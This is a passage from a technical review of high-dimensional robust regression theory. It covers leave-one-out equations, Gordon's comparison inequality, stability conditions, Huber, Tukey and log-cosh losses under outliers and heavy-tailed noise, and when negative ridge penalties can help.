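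Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, trace the way around this obstacle to 2013 work by Noureddine El Karoui, Derek Bean and others. Later authors derived essentially the same equations either from a Gaussian comparison theorem or by analysing an iterative algorithm.

### One observation at a time

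The equations are easiest to understand through a leave-one-out argument. Suppose the features are Gaussian, uncorrelated and of unit variance, and the labels follow the linear model. Let e be the prediction error on observation i of the model fitted without it. Since xᵢ is independent of this fit, e = ε + √R·Z, where ε is the label noise, R is the excess risk and Z is a standard normal variable.

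Putting the observation back pulls the fit towards its label. The error e shrinks to the training residual r, which solves

r + aℓ′(r) = e.

The number a measures how much one observation can change its own prediction, and in the limit it is the same for all observations. The same r attains the minimum in the Moreau envelope of ℓ with θ = 1/(2a). For the square loss, r = e/(1 + a).

Let D be the average rate at which ℓ′(r) changes with e. For a linear model with independent noise, the equations reduce to

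f = nD/(nD + λ), a = (p/n)·f/D,

R = (1 − f)²‖β‖² + f²·(p/n)·V, where V = E[ℓ′(r)²]/D².

The fit keeps a share f of the true coefficients, so β̂ᵀβ is f‖β‖² and the first part of R is the squared bias. V, which takes the place of the noise variance, is the classical formula for the variance of an M-estimator, except that e includes the fit's own error as well as the label noise. R therefore appears on both sides of the equations, and one solves them by iterating from a starting guess.

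For correlated Gaussian features, by the same reasoning, each direction has its own share, hnD/(hnD + λ), where h is the variance in that direction. The two parts of R become sums over directions.

The square loss is a useful check. There D = 1/(1 + a) and V = σ² + R, and solving for R gives

σ² + R = [σ² + (1 − f)²‖β‖²] / (1 − γf²).

This is Wu and Xu's formula when every feature has unit variance. With two features per observation, ‖β‖² = 5, σ² = 1 and λ near zero, f is one half and R is 3.5, which matches the value from Hastie and colleagues. The equations also agree with the earlier result on exact fits, that if p > n, V tends to E[e²] under every loss as λ falls to zero.

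Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, credit El Karoui with showing that maximum likelihood need not give the best loss in this regime. For example, when the noise has a double-exponential distribution, the maximum-likelihood loss is the absolute loss, which has half the error of least squares when there is plenty of data. With noise of scale 1, no penalty and ten observations per feature, the equations above give an excess risk of 0.17 for the absolute loss and 0.22 for the square loss. With two observations per feature, the absolute loss does worse, at about 2.3 compared with 2.0 for the square loss. At that ratio, e consists mostly of the fit's own Gaussian error, for which the square loss is better suited.

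### The scalar problem for any loss

The version that covers non-convex losses is due to Vilucchio and colleagues (2025). Their theorem reduces training to an optimisation over six numbers. For a ridge penalty and uncorrelated unit-variance features, the training objective divided by p converges to the maximum over g, u and v of the minimum over m, q and t of

gt/2 + um − vq/2 − (u²‖β‖² + g²)/(2(v + λ/p)) + (n/p)·E min over z of [ℓ(y − z) + (g/2t)(z − ŷ)²].

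Here ŷ is the prediction for an observation that was not used in the fit. It is jointly Gaussian with xᵀβ, and the numbers m and q determine the covariance of ŷ with xᵀβ and the variance of ŷ.

| Variable | Meaning at the solution |
|---|---|
| m | Overlap β̂ᵀβ |
| q | Squared norm ‖β̂‖² |
| g | Size of the loss slopes: g² is the sum of ℓ′(rᵢ)² divided by p |
| t | Size of the moves z − ŷ that training causes: t² is their sum of squares divided by p |
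| u, v | Multipliers that hold m and q at their values |

The excess risk is ‖β‖² − 2m + q. The ratio t/g is the number a from the leave-one-out argument. When the labels have independent noise, u and v both equal (n/p)D. Setting the six derivatives to zero then recovers the equations for f, a and R. The paper's main text prints the last term with a minus sign, but the derivation in its appendix gives a plus.

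### How the proof works

Training can be written as a problem of minimising over β and maximising over a vector of slopes, one per observation. The random matrix X appears only in a product with both vectors. A 1988 inequality by Yehoram Gordon compares this problem with a simpler one, in which two independent Gaussian vectors replace X. The probability that the original problem's optimal value falls below a level c is at most twice the probability that the simpler problem's does. The simpler problem depends on β mainly through its norm and its overlap with the true coefficients, so only a few variables remain.

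This gives only a lower bound on the training objective. Christos Thrampoulidis and co-authors showed in 2015 that if the loss and penalty are convex, swapping the minimum and the maximum gives the matching upper bound. They extended the method to a broad class of penalised M-estimators in 2018. Without convexity the swap is not available, and *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* notes that the lower bound is generally not tight.

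Vilucchio and colleagues get the upper bound from approximate message passing. This algorithm alternates between updating predictions and updating coefficients, and at each step it subtracts a correction for reusing the same data. With the correction, each iterate behaves like a multiple of the true β plus Gaussian noise, so a few scalars describe it. They start the algorithm from a point built from the solution of the scalar problem and the true β, and show that it converges to coefficients whose training objective equals the lower bound. The minimum cannot exceed this value, so the two bounds meet. With this starting point, the algorithm cannot be used to fit data, since the true β is unknown in practice.

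### The stability condition

The algorithm converges only if small disturbances die out. For a ridge penalty the condition is

(n/p)·E[(aℓ″(r) / (1 + aℓ″(r)))²] < 1.

The left side is the factor by which one round of the algorithm multiplies the mean squared size of a small disturbance. Physicists call this the replicon condition, after work on disordered magnets in the 1970s. Where it fails, the scalar formulas are wrong and a more complicated theory has to replace them. (The printed definition lacks a factor of 1/v². Taken literally, it would make ordinary least squares unstable at ten observations per feature.)

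For the square loss, the left side equals γf², so the condition holds exactly when the denominator of Wu and Xu's formula is positive. With a negative penalty, it fails at the formula's pole. With a convex loss and a positive penalty, the condition always holds. The fraction inside the square is then between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the fraction. The left side is therefore at most n/p times the average fraction, which equals f and is below 1.

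With Tukey's loss, the denominator 1 + aℓ″ can reach zero if a reaches 1.25, because ℓ″ falls as low as −0.8, at a residual of about 0.77 times the cutoff. An observation's residual can then jump between two values after a tiny change in the rest of the data. The factor a stays small when there are many observations per feature. A penalty also limits a, which is at most p/λ.

Besides stability, the theorem requires Gaussian features and a loss that grows without limit, which is why a small cubic term is added to Tukey's loss. Either the penalty must be at least a positive multiple of the squared norm, or the norm must be capped. The labels must also be bounded. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the evidence for the formulas in the paper's own examples comes partly from their agreement with simulations.

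The theorem describes the global minimum, which an analyst may not find. *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* addresses this by counting local minima, for λ ≥ 0. Above some ratio n/p, all local minima have the same error in the limit. Earlier general results required n to exceed a multiple of p log p. In simulations of Tukey regression with 200 features, gradient descent from 30 random starts reached the same solution when n/p was large enough and very different solutions when it was smaller.

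### Outliers that carry no signal

Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Characterisation of the Performance of Robust Linear Regression*, used the convex equations to compare the square, absolute and Huber losses when a share of the labels are outliers. A constant scales how strongly the outlying labels depend on the features. In the main case the constant is zero, so an outlying label is pure noise. They tuned λ and the Huber cutoff for squared error on new data with the same kind of outliers, and for squared error on clean data.

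One of their settings has a signal variance of 1, 30 per cent outliers, a noise variance of 1 for ordinary labels and 5 for outliers. Applying their equations to it gives these excess risks on clean data:

| Setting | Square loss | Huber, cutoff 1 |
|---|---|---|
| n/p = 10, no penalty | 0.358 | 0.248 |
| n/p = 10, best λ | 0.350, at λ near p | 0.243, at λ just under p/2 |
| n/p → ∞, no penalty | 0.090 | 0.029 |

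Huber's loss reduces the error by about 30 per cent compared with least squares at n/p = 10, and tuning λ helps little with either loss. More data do not remove the error, because outliers that carry no signal pull the estimated coefficients toward zero. Least squares converges to 0.7β here, leaving an error of 0.3² = 0.09.

In the limit, all these estimates have the right direction but are too short, and a negative penalty can correct their length. As n/p grows, the best λ for clean data tends to −0.3n for the square loss and about −0.095n for Huber's loss with cutoff 1. In this setting, the best λ for the square loss on clean data changes sign at about 13 observations per feature. This is another case of the regression shift that Patil and colleagues studied, because the coefficients are larger for the clean data than for the training data.

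Vilucchio and colleagues restricted their 2024 search to λ ≥ 0, because the absolute and Huber objectives have no lower bound when λ is negative. Under this restriction, they proved for clean data that none of the three losses recovers β in the limit when the outliers' signal is weaker than normal. They suggested that a negative penalty might work if the search were limited to small enough norms, but left this for future work.

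When new data contain the same proportion and kind of outliers, the target is the diluted 0.7β, and the best λ for the square loss is positive at every n/p. In this setting it is about 4.9p. Huber's loss does not always beat the square loss on this measure. With ten observations per feature and 30 per cent outliers, the best cutoff became infinite once the outliers' noise variance was low enough, which makes the two losses identical. They also performed alike when there were very few outliers.

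### Heavy-tailed noise

Classical theory recommends Huber's loss for heavy-tailed noise. It needs no penalty because it assumes far more observations than features. Adomaityte and colleagues tested this advice at a fixed ratio n/p of observations to features, with Gaussian features and noise that mixes a normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one. Their general formulas come from the replica method, a non-rigorous calculation from physics, and agree with simulations at 1,000 features.

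With λ fixed at a tiny value (p/1,000 in the scaling used here), Huber regression with the best cutoff had an error clearly above the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest average error any method can reach. Tuning λ as well brought the error very close to that minimum, whether the noise variance was finite or infinite. The search covered only λ ≥ 0, and the best value was positive.

The tiny fixed penalty λ also made the optimal cutoff δ jump as n/p varied. The error had one minimum near δ = λ and another at ordinary values of δ, and which was lower depended on n/p. The first probably arises because Huber's loss with a very small cutoff is nearly δ|r|, so dividing the objective by δ gives approximately the absolute loss with a penalty of λ/δ. Shrinking δ to the size of λ therefore gives a sizeable penalty even though λ is fixed, but this option disappears as λ tends to zero.

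With Gaussian features and both settings tuned, the excess risk fell in proportion to p/n even when the noise had infinite variance. Heavier tails raised the constant but did not change the rate.

### Tukey against Huber

Vilucchio and colleagues applied their 2025 theorem to a milder contamination, in which 10 per cent of the labels are pure noise and all noise variances are 1. They tuned λ and the cutoff separately for the square loss, the Huber loss, the Cauchy loss (which grows like a logarithm) and the Tukey loss. The Tukey loss gave the lowest error in recovering β, and the formulas agreed with ten simulated fits at 1,000 features.

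The limit of many observations per feature suggests why. Without a penalty, outliers bias the estimate towards zero, leaving a squared error of 0.010 for the square loss and about 0.006 for the absolute loss. For Tukey's loss the error falls to about 0.002 as the cutoff shrinks, because outliers beyond the cutoff have no influence on the estimate. At finite n/p a very small cutoff also discards most of the data, so the best cutoff balances this loss of data against the bias from outliers.

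The comparison supports Tukey's loss for one noise model at the best possible settings. The theorem holds for each fixed λ and cutoff, but Vilucchio and colleagues did not prove that it also holds when these are chosen by optimisation, and left that to later work. They do not state the range of λ they searched. The theorem requires a positive penalty unless the norm is capped, so the result gives no evidence about whether a negative penalty would have done better.

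### Noise with infinite variance

Agiropoulos (2026), in *The Conjugate Domain Dichotomy*, asks which convex losses keep the error finite when the noise has a finite mean and infinite variance. The answer depends on whether the slope of the loss is bounded. The equations for uncorrelated features show the reason directly. If the slope never exceeds M, the variance part of R is a²(n/p)E[ℓ′(r)²], and a is at most p/λ, so

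R ≤ ‖β‖² + npM²/λ².

The bound does not depend on the noise distribution. With M = 1 and λ = n, the excess risk is at most ‖β‖² + p/n. Under the square loss, V contains σ², so the risk diverges as σ² grows at any fixed λ. Increasing λ with the noise keeps the ridge risk finite, but only because the estimate then shrinks to zero.

Agiropoulos describes the safe losses as those that grow at least linearly, but the argument needs losses that grow at most linearly, such as the absolute, Huber and log-cosh losses.

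In simulations with 2,000 observations, 1,000 correlated features and very heavy-tailed noise, the risk of least squares and of ridge with a fixed penalty kept rising with the noise scale, while the risk of Huber regression levelled off at about 0.19. Agiropoulos divides the risk by the number of features, so 0.19 corresponds to an excess risk of about 190. The simulations show that the error stays bounded, but they do not show that it is small. They also do not locate the best λ, because the Huber penalty was positive and fixed in advance.

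### When Gaussian stand-ins fail

Most of these comparisons use uncorrelated Gaussian features, so they leave out the alignment that makes negative penalties useful under the square loss. The equations also assume that e is a Gaussian variable plus label noise, and whether this holds depends on the inputs.

Yaakoubi and colleagues examined when one can replace real inputs by Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance. By extending the Gaussian comparison argument heuristically to other inputs, they found that the prediction on a new input behaves like

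xᵀμ + (independent Gaussian noise),

where μ is the average estimate over training sets. Its distribution is therefore Gaussian only if xᵀμ is. If μ spreads over many features, xᵀμ is a sum of many small terms and is usually close to Gaussian. If μ favours a few features, their individual distributions remain visible.

Replacing the features with Gaussian ones is safer under the square loss, because the average squared error depends only on means and covariances. Suppose a fit misses a signal feature that takes the values +1 and −1, and the rest of its error is Gaussian with variance 0.25. The mean squared error is 1.25, the same as for a Gaussian feature with matching mean and variance. The mean absolute error is 1.01, but it would be 0.89 with the Gaussian feature. In training, a general loss also weights observations by the size of their errors, so the fitted coefficients can differ from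 those for Gaussian features.

In a classification example with two-peaked features, Yaakoubi and colleagues found that assuming Gaussian inputs predicted too low an error rate, while assuming only that the predictions were Gaussian gave too high a rate. Their formula agreed well with the simulations. It requires a convex loss with a continuous second derivative and a penalty that curves upwards everywhere, so it covers log-cosh loss with a positive ridge penalty but not the absolute, Huber or Tukey losses, or any negative λ.

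## Negative penalties with a general loss, 2025 to 2026

Huber, log-cosh and Tukey regression have no closed-form solution that can be extended to λ < 0, and their objectives are unbounded below there. An analyst who wants a negative penalty with one of these losses therefore has to use a local minimum, and needs to know when one exists and whether it predicts better than the fit at λ = 0.

### A local minimum at moderate norm

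In 2025, Vilucchio and colleagues showed when a local minimum exists for convex losses that grow more slowly than the square. Their general theorem does not directly cover negative λ without a cap on the norm, so they fixed the norm. Let H(q) be the lowest total loss among all coefficient vectors with ‖β‖² = q. At a fixed q, the penalty is the constant λq/2, so the theorem gives the limit of H(q). The objective then reduces to H(q) + λq/2, a function of q alone.

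As q rises from zero, H falls because the model starts to fit the labels. H reaches its minimum at the norm of the unpenalised fit and then rises. When q is very large, the predictions grow in proportion to √q, so under a loss with linear growth H also grows like √q and its slope falls back towards zero.

With λ = −ν, the objective is stationary where H′(q) = ν/2. If ν/2 is below the steepest slope of H, there are two such points. The one with the smaller norm is a local minimum. The other is a local maximum, and beyond it the objective falls for ever. If ν/2 is above the steepest slope, the objective has no stationary point at a finite norm. The critical penalty is therefore

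λ_c = −2 max H′(q).

The paper's appendix contains two small errors that do not change this picture. It sets H′ equal to λ/2 instead of −λ/2, and it describes H as convex, although H′ rises and then falls, which the slope of a convex function cannot do.

The worked example uses Huber's loss with cutoff 1 on the contaminated data of the previous section, where 30 per cent of the labels are pure noise, at ten observations per feature. Vilucchio and colleagues plotted the limiting objective against q for penalties of p, 0, −p, −1.735p (the critical value) and −2.1p, in the scaling used here. They also ran gradient descent with 1,000 features at a penalty between λ_c and zero, though the exact value is missing from the appendix. Runs that started with a norm below that of the local maximum converged to the local minimum and the others diverged, so starting from β = 0 is safe.

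For the same inputs, ridge regression would reach its pole only at a penalty of −(√n − √p)², or about −4.7p. This pole depends only on the inputs, whereas λ_c also depends on the labels. Under Huber's loss, only observations with residuals inside the cutoff add curvature to the objective, so fewer observations counteract the negative penalty, which rewards larger coefficients.

### What the example shows about prediction

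The abstract says that the paper establishes "the optimality of negative regularization" in this kind of regression, but the results concern training. They show that a local minimum exists for penalties down to λ_c and that gradient descent can find it. One plot shows the estimation error during gradient descent, but the paper never compares the errors at different penalties.

We would also not usually expect a negative penalty to help in this example. Wu and Xu proved that under the square loss the best λ is never negative when n exceeds p. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) also stresses this, with the exception of test data that come from a different source than the training data. Training on contaminated labels and testing on clean data falls under that exception.

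The equations of the previous section make the missing comparison possible. The calculations that follow are this text's own. Solved for the example, the equations lose their finite solution at about −1.74p, in agreement with the published λ_c. They also give the excess risk on clean data:

| Observations per feature | Excess risk at λ = 0 | Negative penalty | Excess risk there |
|---|---|---|---|
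| 10 | 0.248 | −p | 0.371 |
| 20 | 0.131 | −p | 0.129 |
| 100 | 0.048 | −8p | 0.026 |

With ten observations per feature, as in the published example, a negative penalty makes the fit much worse. The excess risk at the critical penalty is about 1.75, compared with 1 for predicting zero. With 20 observations per feature, the two columns are nearly equal. With 100, a negative penalty removes almost half of the error by enlarging the coefficients that the outliers have shrunk.

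That last gain does not need a negative penalty, since multiplying the unpenalised Huber fit by 1.18 gives an excess risk of about 0.027. Either correction requires knowing roughly how much the outliers have shrunk the coefficients, which is hard to estimate from the contaminated data alone.

The equations hold only where the left side of the stability condition is below 1. It is about 0.26 at the local minimum for λ = −p and 0.62 at λ_c. At the local maximum for λ = −p, where ‖β‖² is about 22, it is about 1.6. The formula for H is therefore not exact there, but it is still a lower bound by Gordon's inequality, so the true barrier between the local minimum and the region of divergence is at least as high as the formula implies.

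### More features than observations

When p > n, the penalised objective has no local minimum over the full coefficient space at any negative λ, whatever the loss. From here to the end of the one-observation example, derivations without a cited source are also original to this report.

The argument for ridge regression also applies here. If Xw = 0, a small step along w in the direction that lengthens β leaves every prediction unchanged and lowers the penalty term. The lowest loss at a given norm therefore never rises with the norm, so H′ is never positive and λ_c is zero. Kim and Oh reach the same conclusion for the square loss. Their range of usable negative penalties is empty if the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX is zero, as it always is when p > n.

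The remedy is the same as for ridge regression, which is to keep the estimate in the row space. If K is invertible, the residuals r then determine the coefficients,

β = XᵀK⁻¹(y − r),

and the objective becomes a function of n free numbers:

F(r) = Σᵢ ℓ(rᵢ) − (ν/2)(y − r)ᵀK⁻¹(y − r).

In exact arithmetic, gradient descent on β from zero stays in the row space. On a computer, rounding errors add a component outside it, and the negative penalty makes that component grow exponentially at rate ν. Whether this matters depends on how close λ is to the pole. In the example with 10,000 tail features, the smallest eigenvalue of K is about 8.1. Under the square loss with λ = −4, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows less than a millionfold in the time the slowest direction takes to converge to one part in a million, so it is harmless. With λ = −7.5, the same convergence takes so long that the rounding error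 becomes much larger than the fit. Minimising F(r) directly avoids the problem.

### Close to zero, every smooth loss acts like the square loss

Suppose the loss has a continuous second derivative near zero, with curvature ℓ″(0) > 0. Setting the gradient of F to zero gives one equation per observation,

ℓ′(rᵢ) = λ [K⁻¹(y − r)]ᵢ.

At λ = 0 the solution is r = 0, the exact fit. For small λ the residuals are small, so ℓ′(rᵢ) is close to ℓ″(0)rᵢ, and

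r = (λ/ℓ″(0)) K⁻¹y + smaller terms.

To first order in λ, ridge regression with penalty λ/ℓ″(0) has the same residuals as the estimator with loss ℓ and penalty λ, and therefore the same coefficients. The implicit function theorem gives a single smooth path of solutions through λ = 0 to negative λ. The Huber, log-cosh and Tukey losses all have ℓ″(0) = 1, so their solutions match the ridge solution at the same λ to first order.

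The slope of the test error at λ = 0 is thus the ridge slope divided by ℓ″(0), and dividing by a positive number cannot change its sign. Whether a slightly negative penalty beats the interpolator depends on the inputs, the noise and the measure of test error, but not on the training loss. The conditions that Wu and Xu derived for the sign of this slope therefore carry over. So does a small example from Zhao, with one observation and two features. The single training input is (1, 0), and in new data both features have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Enlarging the fitted coefficient then reduces the error exactly when

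ρβ₁β₂ > σ².

The first feature has to substitute for the second, which is absent from the training data, and this helps if the gain exceeds the noise variance. A slightly negative penalty improves a Huber or log-cosh fit under the same condition.

The argument requires an exact fit at λ = 0. When n exceeds p, the residuals at λ = 0 are not small, and the losses already give different estimates.

### Further from zero, a robust loss stops being robust

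A local minimum of F cannot curve downwards in any coordinate, so each residual must satisfy

ℓ″(rᵢ) ≥ ν (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ > 0.

Every residual must therefore lie where the loss curves upwards. Robust losses limit the influence of outliers by having little or no curvature at large residuals, so a negative penalty with p > n rules out the fits they were designed to produce, in which outliers keep large residuals.

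Huber's loss has zero curvature beyond its cutoff δ, so at any local minimum with a negative penalty, every residual lies within δ, where the loss is identical to the square loss. Any such minimum in the row space is therefore the ridge estimate at the same λ. As λ becomes more negative, this minimum disappears when the largest ridge residual reaches δ, which happens before the ridge pole except in degenerate cases. On a given data set, the best Huber fit with a negative penalty can match but not beat the best ridge fit with a negative penalty.

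The 10,000-feature example shows how much room this leaves. The implicit ridge c is 10 there, and a penalty of −ν leaves a residual of about −ν/(c − ν) times the noise on each label. With 100 observations and σ² = 0.1, the largest noise value is typically about 0.87. At the best ridge penalty, about −4, the largest residual is near 0.6, so Huber regression with cutoff 1 gives the same fit and the same excess risk of 0.007, against 0.010 for the interpolator. The solution lasts until roughly

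ν = cδ/(δ + largest noise value),

or about 5.3. If one label were off by 10, it would last only until about 0.9. Ridge regression would still have a solution well below that, although its best penalty would by then be positive.

The largest of n Gaussian noise values grows without limit as n does, so the critical penalty λ_c moves slowly towards zero relative to c. Under the same approximation, increasing n from 100 to a million with c fixed at 10 moves λ_c from −5.3 to about −3.9. In the limit of infinite n, no negative penalty proportional to c leaves a local minimum, which is a serious obstacle for theories that work in that limit. This does not apply to the published example with ten observations per feature, because there the observations inside the cutoff can supply enough curvature for all the coefficients. At λ = −p in that example, nearly 40 per cent of the training residuals lie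 beyond the cutoff.

Log-cosh and Tukey do depart from ridge, but in the wrong direction for robustness. The weighted ridge formula of the previous section can be rewritten as

β = Xᵀ(K + λW⁻¹)⁻¹y,

where the weight on observation i is ℓ′(rᵢ)/rᵢ. Each observation then has its own penalty, λrᵢ/ℓ′(rᵢ). Under log-cosh the factor rᵢ/tanh(rᵢ) is 1.08 at a residual of 0.5 and 1.31 at a residual of 1. With a positive λ, outliers are shrunk more than other observations, which is the usual benefit of the loss. A negative λ makes the penalty most negative for the largest residuals, so the fit overshoots the outlying labels most.

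For Tukey's loss with cutoff κ, the curvature is (1 − r²/κ²)(1 − 5r²/κ²) inside the cutoff and zero outside. It is positive only for residuals smaller than κ/√5, or about 0.45κ, in absolute value. With p > n and a negative penalty, no local minimum can therefore leave an outlier beyond the cutoff. Tukey regression gains its advantage on contaminated data by leaving outliers there.

### The absolute loss

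The absolute loss has no curvature except at its kink. By the argument above, every residual at a local minimum must be zero, since moving a nonzero residual in one direction or the other would lower F. The minimum-norm interpolator is therefore the only possible local minimum in the row space.

Near r = 0,

F(r) − F(0) = Σᵢ ∣rᵢ∣ + ν rᵀK⁻¹y − (ν/2) rᵀK⁻¹r.

The first sum outweighs the second term if ν times the largest absolute entry of K⁻¹y is below 1, and the third term is negligible for small r. The interpolator is then a local minimum. If that product is above 1, the row space contains no local minimum.

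The same threshold applies on the positive side, where the interpolator remains the solution until λ times that largest entry reaches 1. In the 10,000-feature example with σ² = 1, the largest entry is about 0.27, so absolute-loss regression returns the same coefficients for every λ between roughly −3.6 and 3.6. Its test error is constant over that range, and a negative penalty within it cannot undo any of the shrinkage. Finding that the penalty makes no difference near zero under the absolute loss therefore does not show that the interpolator is the best ridge fit.

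The pinball loss behaves the same way because it is also linear on both sides of a kink at zero, but its thresholds differ for positive and negative residuals.

### One observation, five losses

The one-observation example has one signal feature, tiny features whose squares sum to t = 0.5, and no noise, with y = 1 and K = 1.5. The fitted signal coefficient is (1 − r)/1.5, where r is the training residual. The interpolator has r = 0 and gives 0.667. Reaching the ideal value of 1 requires r = −0.5, so the fitted value must exceed the training label.

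For log-cosh, the stationarity condition is

tanh(r) = λ(1 − r)/1.5.

Setting r = −0.5 gives λ = tanh(−0.5) ≈ −0.46. This is slightly less negative than ridge's −0.5 because log-cosh is a little less steep than the square loss at this overshoot.

| λ | Coefficient, ridge | Coefficient, log-cosh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| −0.10 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| −0.25 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| −0.50 | 1.000 | 1.060 |
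| −0.57 | 1.075 | 1.312 |
| −0.60 | 1.111 | no solution |

The two paths are almost identical down to a penalty of −0.25, since tanh(r) differs from r only at third order. Below that, the log-cosh overshoot grows much faster. If the overshoot is s, so that r = −s, the penalty needed to hold the fit there is −1.5 tanh(s)/(1 + s). This reaches its minimum of −0.572 at s = 1.06. For penalties below −0.572, no value of r satisfies the condition.

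The other losses follow from the same calculation:

| Loss | λ that gives the ideal coefficient | λ at which the solution disappears | Coefficient just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −0.50 | −1.50 | grows without limit |
| Huber, cutoff 1 | −0.50 | −0.75 | 1.33 |
| Log-cosh | −0.46 | −0.57 | 1.37 |
| Tukey, cutoff 2 | −0.44 | −0.48 | 1.14 |
| Absolute | none | −1.50 | 0.67 |

Four of the five losses can reach the ideal coefficient, but the margin between the penalty that achieves this and the point where no solution exists shrinks from 1.0 for the square loss to 0.04 for Tukey's. The margin disappears when the cutoff is too small, so Huber's loss cannot reach the ideal coefficient with a cutoff below 0.5, and Tukey's cannot with a cutoff below about 1.32.

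With log-cosh loss, the negative penalty at which the solution disappears depends on y as well as on K, so label noise causes a problem that ridge regression does not have. If the label in the example were 2 instead of 1, the solution would disappear at λ = −0.39, before λ reached the value that was ideal for a label of 1. When the noise is Gaussian, every negative λ therefore has some probability of leaving no solution, and the expected test error at that λ is undefined unless the analyst specifies a fallback, such as the interpolator.

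### The best penalty away from zero

When p > n, Huber regression matches ridge exactly as long as all residuals stay inside the cutoff. If the best ridge penalty on a data set is negative and keeps the residuals inside the cutoff, it is also the best negative penalty for Huber regression. If some residuals would exceed the cutoff, Huber regression has to use a penalty closer to zero.

For log-cosh and Tukey, the best negative penalty is unknown once the residuals are large enough for their paths to differ from the ridge path. The exact error formulas do not extend to this case in any simple way. With p > n and λ below zero, a in the leave-one-out equation r + aℓ′(r) = e is less than −1, so the training residual r has the opposite sign to the held-out error e. If the loss has bounded slope, the equation has such a solution only for moderate values of e, and a Gaussian e falls outside that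 range with positive probability. Vilucchio and colleagues assume bounded labels, which might allow a theory for small enough penalties, but their paper does not treat row-space solutions.

Papers from 2026 on neighbouring problems do not cover negative penalties with a general loss. *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* counts local minima, but assumes λ ≥ 0 and more observations than features. Agiropoulos lists non-convex penalties as an open problem for the Gaussian comparison method. The examples are penalties that select variables, but a negative ridge penalty is also non-convex. Zhao treats only the square loss, as do Kim and Oh.

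The case n > p is also less settled than it is for ridge. The proof that the optimal ridge penalty is never negative in this case uses the fact that least squares is unbiased, but a general M-estimator may be biased in finite samples. In the equations for uncorrelated features, changing λ also changes a, and therefore how strongly the rest of the fit smooths the loss. For ordinary noise this effect is probably too weak to make the optimal penalty negative, but none of the papers above proves that.

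Two other ways of undoing shrinkage do not require finding a local minimum. *Shrinkage to Infinity* studies the first, which multiplies the minimum-norm interpolator by a constant greater than one. All the losses here share that interpolator, so the correction does not depend on the training loss, and the constant can be chosen on a validation sample using any loss. The second is Zhao's stopped path. It does not need a stationary point, so under Huber or log-cosh it would stay finite at any shift, even where the penalised objective has no local minimum. Zhao's theory and experiments do not cover those losses. Their bounded slopes would change the path considerably, because they limit the effect of a large residual on the gradient, while the effect of the shift keeps growing in proportion to the coefficients.
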